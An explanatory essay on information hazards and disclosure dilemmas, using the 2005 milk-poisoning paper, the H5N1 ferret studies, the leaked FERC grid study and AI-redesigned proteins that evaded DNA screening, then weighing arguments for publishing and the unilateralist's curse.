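A data hazard comes from exact details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a capable person needs to work out the details. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough, as with the first nuclear bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already public. Attackers have many ways of doing harm and don't know which would work best, so a public discussion of the worst weaknesses saves them a long search. Bostrom observes that as defenders get better at identifying their greatest vulnerabilities, their conclusions may become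 more useful to an enemy.

An editor can reduce a data hazard by cutting the details from a paper. This does little to reduce an attention hazard, because the title alone may show an attacker where to look.

Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, since ignorance has dangers too, and he does not conclude that people should keep more secrets. Clumsy secrecy can also backfire. When the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former spy's rather dull memoir, the book became a bestseller. Bostrom also quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives officials status and power. Outsiders therefore have some reason to doubt officials who say that a secret protects the public.

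### The milk paper of 2005

Stanford professor Lawrence Wein and his graduate student Yifan Liu found that terrorists could poison a very large number of people through the US milk supply. They recommended better pasteurization, testing milk before delivery, and making the government's voluntary safety guidelines mandatory.

The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences planned to publish the paper in late May 2005. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, asked the Academy to withhold it and called it a "road map for terrorists". According to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, the request surprised Wein, who had discussed the work with the department, the White House and the dairy industry the previous fall. A department official had then asked to see the paper, and when Wein heard nothing more, he assumed there was no problem.

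The Academy delayed the paper for about a month while it met with officials, then published it on June 28. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reports that the Academy made no substantive changes. In an editorial defending the decision, Academy president Bruce Alberts wrote that everything in the paper that terrorists could use was already available on the web. He also argued that open publication would let other scientists correct and improve the analysis, and that a public warning could help the government get every company to follow the voluntary guidelines. The department still disagreed and pointed out that it would have to deal with the consequences if the Academy was wrong.

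Alberts's point about the web is a good answer to a data hazard but a weak one to an attention hazard, because a terrorist who could have found each fact separately might still gain from a paper that collected them and calculated the result. *Federal officials fail at attempt to veil botulism report* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2005) quotes a department spokesman who made roughly this objection, worrying about the information "being packaged the way it was".

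Alberts learned from the month of private talks that dairies had improved pasteurization since the attacks of September 11, 2001, so the country might be safer than the paper estimated. Three dairy organizations went much further in a joint statement quoted in Dairy Foods' *Committed to Security* (2005), saying that safeguards introduced "without fanfare" made the events in the paper highly unlikely or impossible. But Wein told Check that he had seen no perceptible move in the industry or the government toward treating food as a security problem. If the dairies were right, the paper gave terrorists little help, but the public also had less need of the warning. Because the industry had not publicized its work, outsiders could not easily tell who was right.

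After the paper came out, some dairies heated their milk well beyond the legal minimum, which may have created a new risk. Food safety researchers later found that Listeria, a dangerous bacterium, grew faster in strongly heated milk if it got in after pasteurization. They estimated that if all US milk were treated this way, yearly deaths from Listeria in milk would rise from 18 to 670, though the second figure had a wide range. No attack like the one in the paper has become public, but such attacks are rare whether or not anyone writes about them, so their absence is weak evidence about the effect of publishing.

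### Two influenza papers

PNAS and other journals had agreed in 2003 to give extra review to papers that terrorists might misuse. Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, told Check that the milk dispute showed the extra review was not enough, and that editors and scientists needed real guidelines. The government had already created an advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which met for the first time two days after the milk paper appeared.

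The board's hardest case came in 2011, after Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made altered forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets to study human influenza, so the results suggested the virus might be able to start a human pandemic.

In December the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without key details. Its reason, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, was that someone could use the data to create and release a highly dangerous virus. Both journals delayed publication, although the board's advice was not binding.

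By then the public already knew from news reports that such a virus was possible, so removing details from the papers could protect only the data. It would also have kept the data from people who track bird flu and might recognize a dangerous change in a wild virus. The obvious compromise was to send the missing details only to approved researchers. The World Health Organization held a meeting on the dispute in February 2012, and the meeting's report is listed in the National Academies' *Appendix B* (2013). The participants, many of them influenza researchers, doubted that anyone could set up such a system quickly under so many countries' laws. They preferred to publish both papers in full after a delay.

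The board met again on March 29 and 30 and changed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. According to a statement from NIH, the US medical research agency, the members had considered clearer manuscripts, the views of more influenza experts, unpublished data on the disease and security information. They concluded that the results would be directly useful for monitoring influenza. Because the members had new information, the vote doesn't show that their December advice was wrong on the evidence they had then.

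Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, soon complained in a letter to NIH that the speakers and agenda at the March meeting had favored publication. According to MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues*, the letter caused the apparent consensus to collapse. NIH accepted the board's advice anyway, and both papers appeared by the end of June.

The longer-lasting change came from a policy issued on the first day of the meeting. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the policy required federal agencies to regularly review the risks of research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. Such a review can take place before an experiment produces results that might need to be withheld. By the time a journal is considering a manuscript, the research team, the reviewers and often a conference audience already know the results.

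### The grid study that reached the press

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates the reliability of the American power grid. In 2013 its staff simulated the failure of substations and found that an attack on a small part of the grid could black out much of the country.

Jon Wellinghoff, then the commission's chairman, wanted electricity companies and other agencies to know about the analysis. Staff told an official investigation that he "made the decision" to share it so that others could improve security, according to E&E News' *FERC moving to protect 'sensitive' information on the grid*. A senior official had warned that the analysis would make "a very nice road map" for someone planning an attack. In March 2014, after Wellinghoff had left office, the Wall Street Journal reported the study's main conclusion but withheld the list of critical sites. Wellinghoff told investigators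 that he had discussed only the "general nature" of the weaknesses with one journalist. He also said he considered the material unclassified because it came from public sources. This argument resembles Alberts's defense of the milk paper and has the same gap.

The commission had never settled whether the study was classified. Its staff called the material highly sensitive but unclassified, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015). Two experts authorized to classify documents thought that parts of it might be classified. The inspectors told the commission this in April 2014, but Government Executive (2015) reports that the commission only set the documents apart and did not immediately ask for a ruling. The study went without a formal review for nearly a year, which left the people who had received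 it without settled rules for handling it.

Congress reacted to the leak by tightening secrecy. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2014) two weeks after the article, Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska called for action to prevent the "undue release" of sensitive information about the grid. In December 2015 Congress created a protected category for such information. The law exempts this information from freedom of information requests. It also required the commission to set penalties for commission and Department of Energy officials who knowingly release it without permission. Each designation lasts up to five years, but officials can renew it. Under the law, the commission must also help companies and agencies share the information, which was Wellinghoff's stated aim. The commission adopted detailed rules in November 2016.

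It is hard to credit the article with any repairs, because the commission ordered new rules for protecting the most important sites on March 7, 2014, five days before the article appeared. Earlier press coverage of an April 2013 attack, in which gunmen damaged a California substation, may have put pressure on the commission. Those reports of a real event gave attackers less help than an official ranking of targets.

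### A gap in DNA screening

Laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialist companies, which use software to compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that freely available AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software did not reliably recognize them.

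The discovery dates from 2023. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for a workshop that October with Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the Nobel Prize winner David Baker. They tested redesigned sequences against the screening at four DNA companies, and nearly all the sequences passed. At the workshop they showed a paper about the finding to Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, who advised them not to distribute the paper.

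They told the companies instead. Microsoft and several DNA suppliers then worked on a repair for ten months, according to Healthcare Digital's *Microsoft*. The team posted a preliminary report in December 2024, and Science published the full paper on October 2, 2025, about two years after the discovery. That delay was roughly eight times the 90 days that software companies had come to expect, although the repair was also software.

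Wittmann and colleagues report that the updated tools caught, on average, about 97 percent of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to keep their original function. The team made none of the proteins, so they relied on computer predictions to judge which sequences were likely to work. The 2023 trial was much smaller, so it is a poor baseline for measuring the improvement.

The patches do not help if a customer orders from a company that does no screening. They also require the new protein to somewhat resemble a known one. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, said the next challenge is predicting which proteins of concern people might create. Such a protein may be unrelated to any on a company's list. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) warns that general AI models make specialized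 biological tools easier to use, while automated laboratories let untrained people do sophisticated work.

Wittmann and colleagues had to let other scientists check the paper without giving everyone the sequences. They entrusted the sensitive data and software to IBBIS, an international nonprofit that works on the safety of biological research. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement. The material is divided into tiers by how dangerous it could be. Applicants state their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts judges whether they are legitimate researchers with a relevant purpose. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material openly once the danger has passed, and another trusted organization would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft has provided an endowment so that the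 program does not depend on yearly grants.

Science accepted these terms, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access. In 2012, the influenza experts had thought this kind of system too difficult to set up. But the committee has to judge strangers' intentions from an application, and an approved researcher could still leak the data. One of the paper's authors, Tessa Alexanian, worked at IBBIS, so IBBIS helped to produce the results and also decides who may check them.

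Companies that screen DNA orders need a list of harmful sequences to check against, but the list is itself dangerous because it could show someone what to make. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes one solution, a free system that began at MIT's Media Lab in 2019. It encrypts both the customer's order and the list, then compares them without decrypting either. This keeps the customer's design private and prevents anyone from reading the list.

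The flaw in DNA screening was easier to report and fix than those in the milk and grid cases. A few companies ran most of the screening, so the people who found the flaw knew whom to tell, and the companies could fix it by updating software.

### Arguments for publishing, and the replies

Wein believed that publicity makes owners act. Citizens who know about a weakness can press officials who would otherwise put off the work. Secrecy also keeps warnings from people who could use them. British councils, for example, learned of Exercise Alice only after the pandemic it might have helped them prepare for. The DNA companies, however, made their repairs before the public heard of the problem. There were few of them, and their business depends on customers trusting their safeguards. A finder has a better case for going public when the repairs depend on thousands of farms with little interest in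 spending money.

A second argument is that open work gets better criticism. The milk paper's estimate may have been too high because its authors did not know about recent improvements, and with more readers, someone would probably have caught this sooner. Private reviewers can find such mistakes too, as the Academy's talks with officials showed. But there are few of them, and the agency that picks them is often the one the findings would embarrass.

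The third argument is that attackers may already know about a vulnerability, in which case secrecy only keeps defenders ignorant. This argument is strong when the attacker is a government with its own laboratories. It is weaker for a small group that has never considered milk or substations as targets, and such a group is the most likely to learn something from a newspaper.

Opponents of publication reply that information is easy to copy and nobody can recall it, so an editor can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to publish. However, waiting can also do irreversible harm if an attack that a warning might have prevented happens during the delay.

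Slow repair makes the choice even harder. Suppose a weakness would take 20 years to repair if it stayed secret, with a 1 percent chance of an attack each year. The chance of at least one attack before the repair is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. If publication triples the yearly chance to 3 percent but shortens the repair to 5 years, the overall chance falls to about 14 percent. If the repair takes 10 years instead, it rises to about 26 percent. As a rough rule, publication reduces the danger if it shortens the repair by a larger factor than it raises the yearly chance of attack. Nobody had good figures for either factor in any of the four disputes.

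Publishers can also release only part of a finding. The Wall Street Journal printed the grid study's conclusion without the list of sites, and Science printed the DNA paper without the sequences. Readers learned about the problems without attackers getting the most useful data. Partial publication works less well when the general idea is the dangerous part.

### One decision among many finders

When several people can each publish a weakness on their own, they will publish too often as a group, even if each means well and judges carefully. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose ten people separately discover a weakness that should stay private, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65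 percent.

| Number of finders | Chance of publication if each errs 1% of the time | If each errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |

The most optimistic of the ten decides for everyone, even though nobody in the example is selfish or unusually careless. A larger group is likely to include someone more optimistic, so easier searching makes the problem worse by increasing the number of finders.

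The calculation assumes that the finders make mistakes independently. If all ten always made the same mistake, perhaps because they had asked the same adviser or AI model, the chance of publication would stay at 10 percent. Real groups fall somewhere in between, so 65 percent is too high for finders who tend to think alike.

The opposite error is withholding a warning the public needs. If ten officials must all approve the warning and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one blocks it is about 65 percent, by the same arithmetic. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and compare it to a veto in the UN Security Council. A government that responds to a leak by requiring more signatures may end up blocking warnings the public needs.

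They suggest several remedies. The finders can share what they know, although in this case sharing may spread the secret. Each finder can also require a wider margin of benefit before acting alone. In one version of their model with four finders, the best margin for each is as large as the typical error in their estimates. Or the group can leave the decision to an institution or a majority vote.

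The main objection comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay published online, notes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that the historical record does not clearly favor conformity. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the cases that turned out well, and that scholars of earlier centuries deferred so much to authority that some rashness did them good. Scientists now win prizes for being first, so more rashness may no longer help. This answer is plausible, but they offer no count of good and bad leaks to support it.

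The influenza board's vote on Fouchier's paper shows how much the outcome can depend on the decision rule. Twelve members wanted to publish and six did not. The paper would have come out if any member could release it alone, and it would have stayed secret if any member could veto it. A majority vote keeps the boldest or most cautious member from deciding alone, but the result still depends on what the voters hear, which was Osterholm's complaint.
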